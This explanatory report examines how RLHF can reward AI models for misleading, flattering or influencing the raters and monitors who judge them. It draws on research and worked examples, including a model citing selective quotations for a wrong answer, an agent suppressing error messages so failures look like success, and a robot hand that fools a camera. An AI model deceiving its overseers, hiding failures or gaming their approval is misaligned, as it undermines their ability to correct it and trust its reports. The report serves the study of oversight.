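# How AI models can shape the judgments of the people who oversee them

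## How human judgment enters AI training and testing

Companies that build AI language models rely on people to judge what the models produce. Some score answers during training, most often as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. Others try to provoke bad behavior before release, or review records of what a model has done in use. Their judgment is a useful check only while it stays independent of the model. But the text a model writes can change what its readers believe, remember or will accept. If it changes the people judging the model, their judgments become less reliable, and training on those judgments may reward the model for influencing them.

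In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave paid readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), far more than most people can read in that time. One question was whether the Belphins in a science-fiction story are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but the model answered that they are aliens and supported this with fragments picked from the story. The reader, who had the story at hand and would earn $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, accepted the answer because it "provides the evidence needed." Checking quotations against the source is sensible when time is short, but it does not help much when the quotations are real and the conclusion is wrong.

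### Raters, red-teamers and monitors

In this report, an overseer is anyone whose judgment developers use to train, test or monitor a model. The largest group is raters, who score or compare outputs, usually for pay. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a developer signs a contract with a data vendor, agrees with it on long written instructions that cover many corner cases, and then receives the ratings in weekly batches. A smaller contract runs for about six weeks and costs around $500,000. The rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a five- or eight-point scale, though the developer often uses only which answer the rater preferred. Ordinary users also rate outputs when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies.

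Developers prefer human judgments of text from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because the model seems to learn more from those comparisons. As a result, the model that will learn from a judgment has often written the text being judged. In longer conversations, the rater may also have written the prompts. Lambert lists as an open question whether someone else should then judge the responses, to limit sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy.

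Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that developers find its faults before release. Their findings inform decisions about whether to release the model and with what safeguards, and developers can also use these failures in training. Red-teamers may have long exchanges with a single model, which expose them to it in a different way than glancing at two short answers would.

Monitoring happens later, once a model is in use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes an automated monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviews a coding agent's actions and internal reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to people, who decide whether something went wrong. They see only the cases the monitor selects, and part of the record is reasoning written by the monitored model.

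People now make a small share of the judgments used in AI training and testing. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the cost of a comparison by an AI model at less than a cent. In mathematics and programming, automated checkers can often determine whether an answer is right. But developers still pay people to judge difficult items and to establish the ground truth for evaluations, so people handle many of the cases in which errors are hardest to see.

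### How RLHF turns verdicts into behavior

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The standard method, which goes back to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, has three steps.

The developer first collects comparisons, in which raters choose between two answers to each prompt $x$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating these choices as ground truth, because raters work under instructions and time pressure and may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

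Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings and stands in for the raters from then on. It gives each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for the first answer gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which pushes the scores of winning answers above those of losing ones.

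Suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85 points. Whether an answer is true affects its score only through the raters' choices. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

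In the last step the developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, minus a penalty for straying:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without a penalty like this, training for a higher score can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language or nonsense. The penalty is heaviest for text that the starting model would almost never have written. The starting model would sometimes write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, with quotations, so the penalty probably does little to prevent such arguments.

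### What is true, what people approve and what the reward model predicts

Most of the argument about influence concerns the gaps between three quantities, which Wen and colleagues write as $R^*$, $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^{\text{train}}$. The first is true quality, such as whether an answer is correct. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The second is what one person approves under ordinary working conditions. The third is the reward used in training, usually a reward model's prediction of that approval. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise separates the fitted reward, which approximates human preferences, from the true reward, which is unobserved.

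When a score fails to predict human approval, developers can often tell by reading a few outputs. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer whose barely readable summaries earned high marks from an automatic score. Developers can also check statistically, as in a test Lambert recounts by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Researchers split their set of human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a model to score well on one reward model and tracked its scores on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first no longer came with gains on the second. This test is good at detecting quirks of a particular reward model but poor at detecting weaknesses of the raters, because both halves came from the same set of human judgments and would share those weaknesses.

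The gap between approval and truth is harder to notice because the person inspecting the outputs can make the same mistake as the raters. One measure of this gap is the false approval rate (usually called the false positive rate in papers), which is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. Wen and colleagues found that this rate rose after RLHF.

Hiring more raters reduces only some errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has low bias, and noise does tend to average out. But if a style of argument misleads most raters in the same direction, their errors won't average out, and a larger sample would only train the reward model to reproduce the shared error more reliably.

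### Three ways for a verdict to go wrong

The reader of the Belphins story could have reached a bad verdict in at least three ways. The remedies differ, though people often discuss bad verdicts as a single problem.

The simplest case is a misleading output, which causes one wrong verdict but doesn't change how well the person judges later outputs. More time or a second opinion might have prevented the error.

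Lasting influence is a change in a judge's beliefs, memory or standards that affects later verdicts. A judge who has read hundreds of well-quoted answers might come to accept quotation as proof, and would then approve badly reasoned answers that contain quotations, whether a model or a person wrote them. The developer would have to replace the judge or find a way to restore the judge's standards, because correcting the original verdict would not undo the change.

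The third is drift from fatigue or working conditions, which would happen even if humans had written every answer. A reader may skim everything five hours into a shift. Pay per item, a deadline or a new set of instructions can also change verdicts. Rest or a better contract helps reduce this drift.

Lasting influence and drift can look identical, since in both cases the same person might give different verdicts in March than in January. Distinguishing them requires a comparison group that does the same job for the same hours on different text. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a rater's own preferences as an open question in the field. The causes can also combine, as a tired judge is presumably easier to mislead.

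### What raters are for

A model's answer sometimes gives a rater a good reason to change their verdict, so a changed verdict may not be an error. Whether it is one depends on what the rater was there to contribute, which developers seldom spell out. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for raters (Coyne's "annotators"), who can be an extension of the designers, a source of evidence, or an authority.

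A rater who serves as an extension of the designers judges cases that they have no time to judge themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose team wrote that it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff when choosing raters. Designers may overrule such raters whenever they like. If a rater changes a verdict, the change is an error if the new verdict differs from what the designers would have said, even if the rater has noticed something they missed.

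Raters who serve as evidence tell designers something they did not already know, and it would be irrational to ignore them. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF in this category, because the company mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, a change that brings a rater's verdict closer to the truth is an improvement, whatever caused it. If it concerns what a community finds offensive, even a well-reasoned change can make the evidence worse. A rater who has read thousands of AI answers and grown to like their manner represents the public less well. In both cases, when one model's text sways many raters, their agreement no longer gives designers independent confirmation.

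Authority is a stranger idea to apply to people doing paid piecework. On this view, raters' decisions give designers reasons to act because the raters are a random or representative group, somewhat like a small legislature. Coyne thinks this fits politically controversial matters, such as whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election or decline to answer. There may be no accepted standard for calling such a verdict mistaken, but the way raters reached it can still be wrong. If the model being judged also persuaded the raters, their verdict seems tainted, as a jury's would be after a private talk with the defendant.

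In practice, the roles are not clearly separated. InstructGPT's raters were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," and Coyne points out that a rater could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Coyne proposes separating the qualities that raters judge and deciding the raters' role for each one. Until developers do that, they can identify a shift in verdicts about facts as an error if they have an answer key, but when verdicts about tone or offensiveness shift, they may be unable to tell whether the rater's judgment has been corrupted or the rater has reconsidered.

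### Where the disagreement lies

Some people argue that training rewards models for influencing the judge, because it reinforces whatever wins the judge's approval, and misleading the judge sometimes does. Sceptics reply that the danger is overstated, and some doubt that models mislead judges at all unless researchers deliberately induce it. Others accept that an unaided judge is vulnerable but argue that better procedures can protect the judge, such as having a second model criticize the first or having two models debate.

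Four questions divide these views, and experiments can address each of them:

- Does training on human approval teach models to mislead evaluators?
- Can a conversation with an AI change what people remember and believe?
- Do people who judge AI outputs for months begin to judge differently, and if they do, is the cause the text or the job?
- Do the protective procedures work when the judges are real people?

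## The case that training rewards influence over the judge

When a person scores a model's outputs, an output can score higher by being better or by changing what the person sees, believes or wants. Training uses only the score, so it tends to reinforce both kinds of output. People who make this argument stress that the model only has to produce, at some point, an output that happens to sway the judge. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone or having any concept of a judge.

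*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites an early case from 2017, when Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and two colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched from one camera angle, and the hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. In 2021 Christiano and others described the general problem. A judge with a partial view could give accurate feedback only by drawing out what the AI knows about the situation, and nobody knew how to do that reliably.

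Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued more broadly in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes this argument as its starting point. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave the idea formal terms by separating the reward function that designers intend from the one actually implemented, which can change over time. When training uses human feedback, the implemented function includes the person giving it. If a system's actions can alter the implemented function, altering it is another way to score well.

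### How training magnifies a small bias

The influence does not have to be strong. The RLHF objective described earlier (reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model) has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

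$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \cdot e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(reward gap / penalty weight).

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one has a more confident tone, and raters prefer it 55 to 45. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.20. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the exponent is about 2.0, so training multiplies the odds of the confident tone by about 7.4. A model that began by choosing each tone half the time would then choose the confident one about 88% of the time, or about 98% with a penalty weight of 0.05. The model would reproduce the raters' 55-to-45 split only with a penalty weight of 1.

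This does not prove that training generally leads to disaster. Behavior that is very rare to begin with stays rare after multiplication. If the starting model used the confident tone once in a thousand answers, the same training would bring it to about seven in a thousand. The formula also applies to good traits, so if raters prefer accurate answers 55 to 45, training magnifies that preference too. The outcome depends on which features of an answer are rewarded when accuracy and influence conflict.

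In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They took prompts that reveal such a belief and divided the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Training increases agreement exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's answers is higher for those that agree than for those that correct. When training is light, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average rewards.

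They then traced the reward gap back to the raters. Their measure is the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over all pairings of the two. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly, a positive average means that light training makes the trained model more sycophantic. If the fit is imperfect, the result still holds as long as the average is large enough compared with the error.

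Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without training making the model more sycophantic, because strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose nine out of ten corrections lose to flattery by 60 to 40, and the tenth, an unusually clear one, wins 99 to 1. Raters would choose flattery in about 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds would slightly favor correction, and training would make the model less sycophantic. Under heavy training, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few agreeing answers with extreme scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

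Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added hints of a mistaken belief, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Because the researchers told the model which kind of answer to write, this figure measures how often the reward models favored agreement, not how often a model would agree without being told to.

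They also tested whether the lean predicts behavior. They sampled several answers from an ordinary model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a simple substitute for training. Choosing from more samples made the kept answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward leaned towards agreement, and more truthful on the rest. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the same mechanism can also favor truthfulness, and the reward favored correction on most prompts.

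Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favor agreement. An agreeable answer may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, and a rater who does share it may be choosing the answer that seems right. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers offer this as a conjecture, and it bears on Lambert's open question about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should rate the answers.

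Comparing raters with one another will not expose a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about shifts caused by working conditions.

### When the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption, made so far, that raters stay the same while the model adapts to them. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has a system that takes actions, a world that changes in response, and a fixed function that assigns rewards. To this they add the person's "cognitive state," meaning the preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system. An action can then change the person as well as the world, and the same action can earn a different reward depending on the person's cognitive state.

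Their main example concerns a man named Bob and a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His scores are:

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step according to his preferences at that step, and training maximizes the total score. This is roughly how a recommender system works when it learns from clicks. Leaving Bob alone earns 10 points per step, while showing him conspiracies earns −100 on the first step and +100 on each step after that. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 points and influencing him earns zero. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. For any horizon longer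 than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted, even though natural Bob hates the idea.

Bob's numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Carroll and colleagues proved a theorem for cases where the person has two possible states, nothing is random, and the change cannot be undone. If the average reward per step is higher after the influence than under the best policy without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon includes the influence, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time initial loss.

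One fix is to judge everything by Bob's initial preferences. This works if Bob starts in his natural state, because each step of doing nothing scores +10 and each conspiracy scores -100, so the system leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep feeding him conspiracies. If he stopped being a conspiracy theorist, the system would score best by converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in." Recording his preferences again later may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask for more conspiracies.

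Judging a system by the person's initial state can even lead it to change that state. In another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, and it keeps encouraging him after he has come to dislike being a poet. By his new standards, he loses 10 points at every step. So freezing the judge's standards removes the reward for changing them, but the system can still change the person, who has no say afterwards.

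RLHF differs from both arrangements because a rater reads an answer before judging it. Carroll and colleagues liken it to a rule under which the person, as they are at the end, evaluates everything that came before. For Bob this is worse than scoring each step as it happens. After a single conspiracy, he is already influenced when he gives his verdict, and he awards +100, compared with +10 if the system had left him alone. The initial loss disappears, so influence earns more reward even over one step. They suggest that flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information can all be understood as ways of influencing readers to approve of the answer they have just read.

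The comparison is simplified, as they acknowledge. A rater who reads one answer is unlikely to change as thoroughly as Bob. They also classify ordinary RLHF as short-sighted because it scores each answer separately. However, shortening the training horizon removes only some of the incentives to influence people.

Adding up Bob's scores assumes that a point means the same thing to natural Bob and influenced Bob, and nothing in the feedback establishes that. A defender of adding them could object that the example is rigged. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad, natural Bob should have scored it far below −100, and influence would no longer give the higher total. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on indefinitely.

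Some influence is good, which is a harder problem for anyone hoping to train influence away. Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI fitness trainer could nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while tired, but is glad of them once energized. Her case has the same scores and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would at least hesitate to say the same about Diana, so no rule based only on scores and transitions can give the intuitively right answer in both cases. Someone has to decide which version of the person counts, and the same choice arises for a rater whose verdict changes after reading a model's argument.

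Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including those above, and found that each either rewards objectionable influence in some case or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. One cautious objective permits a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system, which leaves only inaction for Bob and Diana. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a compromise that accepts change but caps how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. The cap still needs a baseline, and for an educational system the right comparison might be a human tutor, who changes people on purpose.

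### When the judge sees only part of the work

A judge whose standards never change can still reward the wrong behavior if they see too little of what the AI does. In a model by Lang and colleagues, the AI knows the full state of its environment, but the judge sees only some observations, such as a log file. The judge knows this view is partial, so when comparing two logs, they estimate what probably happened in each and prefer the one with the higher expected value. If the developer then trains the AI as though the judge had seen everything, the AI learns to make its work look as good as possible to the judge.

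Call the true value of a policy $J$ and its apparent value $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. The judge sometimes rates an outcome too highly and sometimes not highly enough. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then:

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

Unless one policy is best on both measures, switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which can happen only if overestimates rise or underestimates fall. This is nearly the whole proof of the paper's central theorem, that the policy RLHF selects must show at least one of two failures.

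Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the policy looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more. They count a policy as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to. The other failure, overjustification, occurs when the policy reduces the judge's underestimates but does worse work as a result. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor describing last week's work in detail. This informs the advisor better but hurts the research, because a 15-minute account would have left time to plan what comes next.

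Both failures appear in small examples about installing software. In one, an agent has earned 1 point by installing a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. Success earns 10 more points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't show in the log. The judge dislikes this, and hiding a failure loses 1 further point.

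Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a judge who sees no mention of CUDA in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it never tried. The judge therefore values such a log at −2 on average, and a visible failure at −4. An agent that reports errors openly earns 3.5 points on average, and the judge's estimate is also 3.5. An agent that hides them earns only 3, but the judge's estimate is 4.5, so training selects it. This judge is already quite suspicious, but with these numbers, training would stop favoring hidden errors only if the judge were more than 83% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA meant a hidden failure.

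A judge can also be too suspicious. If the installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the driver. But a judge who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will punish an agent that stopped. The agent then scores better by attempting an installation that will probably fail and showing every error.

A related example reverses what silence means. The agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a software library. By default, a successful installation produces no message, so a judge who sees nothing must guess whether the agent succeeded or skipped the job. The agent can instead produce a long log that proves success but annoys the judge. The table gives outcomes for all four cases, with the annoyance set at 1 point.

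| Task and chance of success | What the judge makes of silence | Behavior that training selects | Apparent value | True value | Best possible true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Install and hide any errors | 4.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Attempt a nearly hopeless installation openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% sure of success | Skip the installation | 5.5 | 1 | 3 |
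| NumPy, 50% | 10% sure of success | Install with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the two cases where the judge estimates the value correctly, the agent still does worse than it could. A developer who measured only whether judges were fooled would miss both cases.

Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on the choices of a simulated judge and found that behavior switched almost exactly where the theory predicted. Building the judge's beliefs into the training process produced the best behavior in three of the four cases, though they attributed one of those results to luck. The method has a basic limit in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide errors. Even unlimited feedback therefore cannot show how the judge would value the two separately.

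The method also requires the developer to know what the judge believes, and those beliefs can change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviors they preferred. Lang and colleagues leave out the possibility that the AI itself might change the judge's beliefs. Their judge has fixed standards and reads a log that depends only on what happened. When an overseer reads a model's own account of its work, the model writes part of the evidence, which presumably gives it more ways to look good than it has in their examples.

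### From an incentive to actual behavior

These results describe the best policy for a given reward, and real training may never reach it. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows every state a person could be in and how the system's actions move the person between them. Lang and colleagues model the judge as a formula, and their CUDA example has seven states.

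A behavior also has to occur during training before it can be reinforced. Bob's system would have to lose 100 points and then persist before the gains appeared, and training that samples mostly familiar behavior might never produce that sequence. Misleading answers are easier to find because a language model already writes some of them, and each one receives its score immediately.

Another obstacle to training models to have lasting influence over raters is that, in ordinary RLHF, each answer gets credit only for its own score. If an answer made a rater more lenient for the following month, later answers would score higher, but the answer that caused the leniency would get no credit for it. Leniency could still build up as a side effect if the answers that win approval today also happen to lower the rater's standards. Training would reward the change directly only if it scored whole conversations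 or weeks of use together, as some recommender systems do.

The robot hand does show that a system trained on human judgments can learn to look successful without doing the task. But it did so in a simulator, by exploiting a camera angle, and it did not change what the evaluators believed about grasping. The theory shows that influencing a judge can increase a model's reward, and that in some settings it must do so under an ideal optimizer, but not how often real language models learn to do this or how often honest work would have earned the same approval more easily. Answering those questions requires experiments that train models on people's approval and then check the models' answers against the truth.

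## The case that the danger is overstated

An incentive to influence judges does harm only if models often succeed and the judges' verdicts substantially affect training. Sceptics doubt both, arguing that paid raters are harder to sway than ordinary users, that AI changes minds mostly by supplying information, and that its success in persuasion experiments has not been matched outside them. They also point out that machines now do much of the judging. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Much of the evidence comes from research on voters, so it may not fully apply to overseers.

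### Paid raters and ordinary users

The best-known failure of human feedback in a commercial product involved users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered people too much. In May the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said before release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good.

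A sceptic can read this as a failure of thumbs-up feedback from users, which paid evaluators partly noticed. Users who press thumbs-up have no instructions, usually see only one answer and have no duty to check it. They also asked the question, so they may hold the belief that the answer flatters. Paid raters have guidelines to follow and often judge answers to someone else's question. On this view, we can learn little about what raters reward from evidence that users reward flattery.

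The difference removes only some of the causes. A rater who judges other people's questions is less likely to share the mistake that an answer agrees with, but an agreeable answer may still seem more supportive, as Shapira and colleagues suggested. A rater who wrote the prompts is in a position similar to a user's.

Raters also sometimes have little time. The paid readers in Wen and colleagues' study had only three minutes, and they approved wrong answers at a higher rate after the model's RLHF training. Sceptics can reply that a later attempt to replicate the study failed.

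Payment alone also doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) recruited some people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and others through ads on Meta. In the transcripts, the Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage with the chatbot than those recruited through Meta. They were discussing politics, not grading answers, so this is only indirect evidence about raters. But AI developers also recruit people willing to read and respond for money.

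### Persuasion and manipulation

People who judge a model's arguments need to be open to changing their minds. If an answer tells a rater about a drug interaction they didn't know about, they should rate it higher. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses that process by deceiving them. If AI mostly persuades rather than manipulates, many of the changed verdicts that worry critics may be improvements.

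Research on political conversations gives this view some support. Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK. Models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, regards persuasion by facts as good news. Stafford concedes that it could start an arms race to find, distort or invent facts, but doubts that facts would lose all their value.

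But people respond to apparent facts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) counted the checkable claims that human and AI persuaders made. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up was 0.05.

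These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims are associated with more persuasion. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would be the most worrying for raters, because a model could exploit it without having a strong case.

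Suppose a rater accepts 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. Then 67% of the accepted answers are right. Now suppose the model adds more claims to every answer, and the rater starts accepting 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The model earns more reward, but only 62% of the accepted answers are right, so each approval is weaker evidence of quality.

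Simon's distinction doesn't settle such cases. The selective quotations in the Belphins example look like persuasion, because the reader could check them, but also like deception, because they supported a false conclusion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, avoids the problem by counting deception as a form of persuasion. For verdicts about facts, it is probably more useful to ask whether an argument raises acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. When raters judge tone or offensiveness, there may be no answer key for making that comparison.

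The sceptical argument also assumes that people use their freedom to reject a reason. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person. Participants in pilot studies often described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

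Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as a human or an AI when it argued that immigrants in the US illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition. Perhaps the AI label matters less on political questions, where people already have views to defend. If so, the label would affect raters more on questions they don't care about, which may be most of the questions they see.

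### The gap between the laboratory and the world

If AI can out-argue experts, political campaigns and intelligence agencies should be using it with visible success, but *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that they aren't. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbots. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. Tadepalli takes these figures from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), which describes a growing number of campaigns trying such chatbots. The figures measure only one campaign's reach and don't show whether the people who replied changed their minds.

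Tadepalli also looks for effects on the election as a whole. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because ads differ from conversations and a modest effect could easily be hidden by everything else that moves an election. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. But since these operations failed to find an audience, their scores don't show whether they would have persuaded one.

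Simon thinks attention is the main obstacle, and Chen and colleagues measured how hard it is to get. They ran ads on Meta that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the ad, 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. The researchers assumed that each conversation would raise support for a policy by five percentage points, roughly the effect that remained about a month after their survey experiment. On that assumption, showing the ad to 10,000 people would persuade about four of them, compared with 500 if all 10,000 had the conversation.

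Simon cites the same study's estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–$74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video ads. However, the comparison assumes that chatbots keep their full laboratory effect in the real world while ads keep only 1% of theirs, the lowest guess among the 12 experts the researchers consulted. With the median guess of 14%, ads would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. The study therefore supports the sceptics more strongly than its headline figures do.

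Models have improved since then, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer ones outperform campaign ads in surveys. But Tappin's *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes the general point that a message's effect on the public depends on how many people see it as well as how much it moves each of them. Researchers quoted in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* add that the long, information-dense exchanges that persuade best may also be the hardest to bring about.

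Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who were already using a chatbot. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

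The hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The hidden persuasion may have had less effect because the topic came up too rarely or because passing remarks persuade less than a sustained argument, and either explanation is reassuring about everyday use. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

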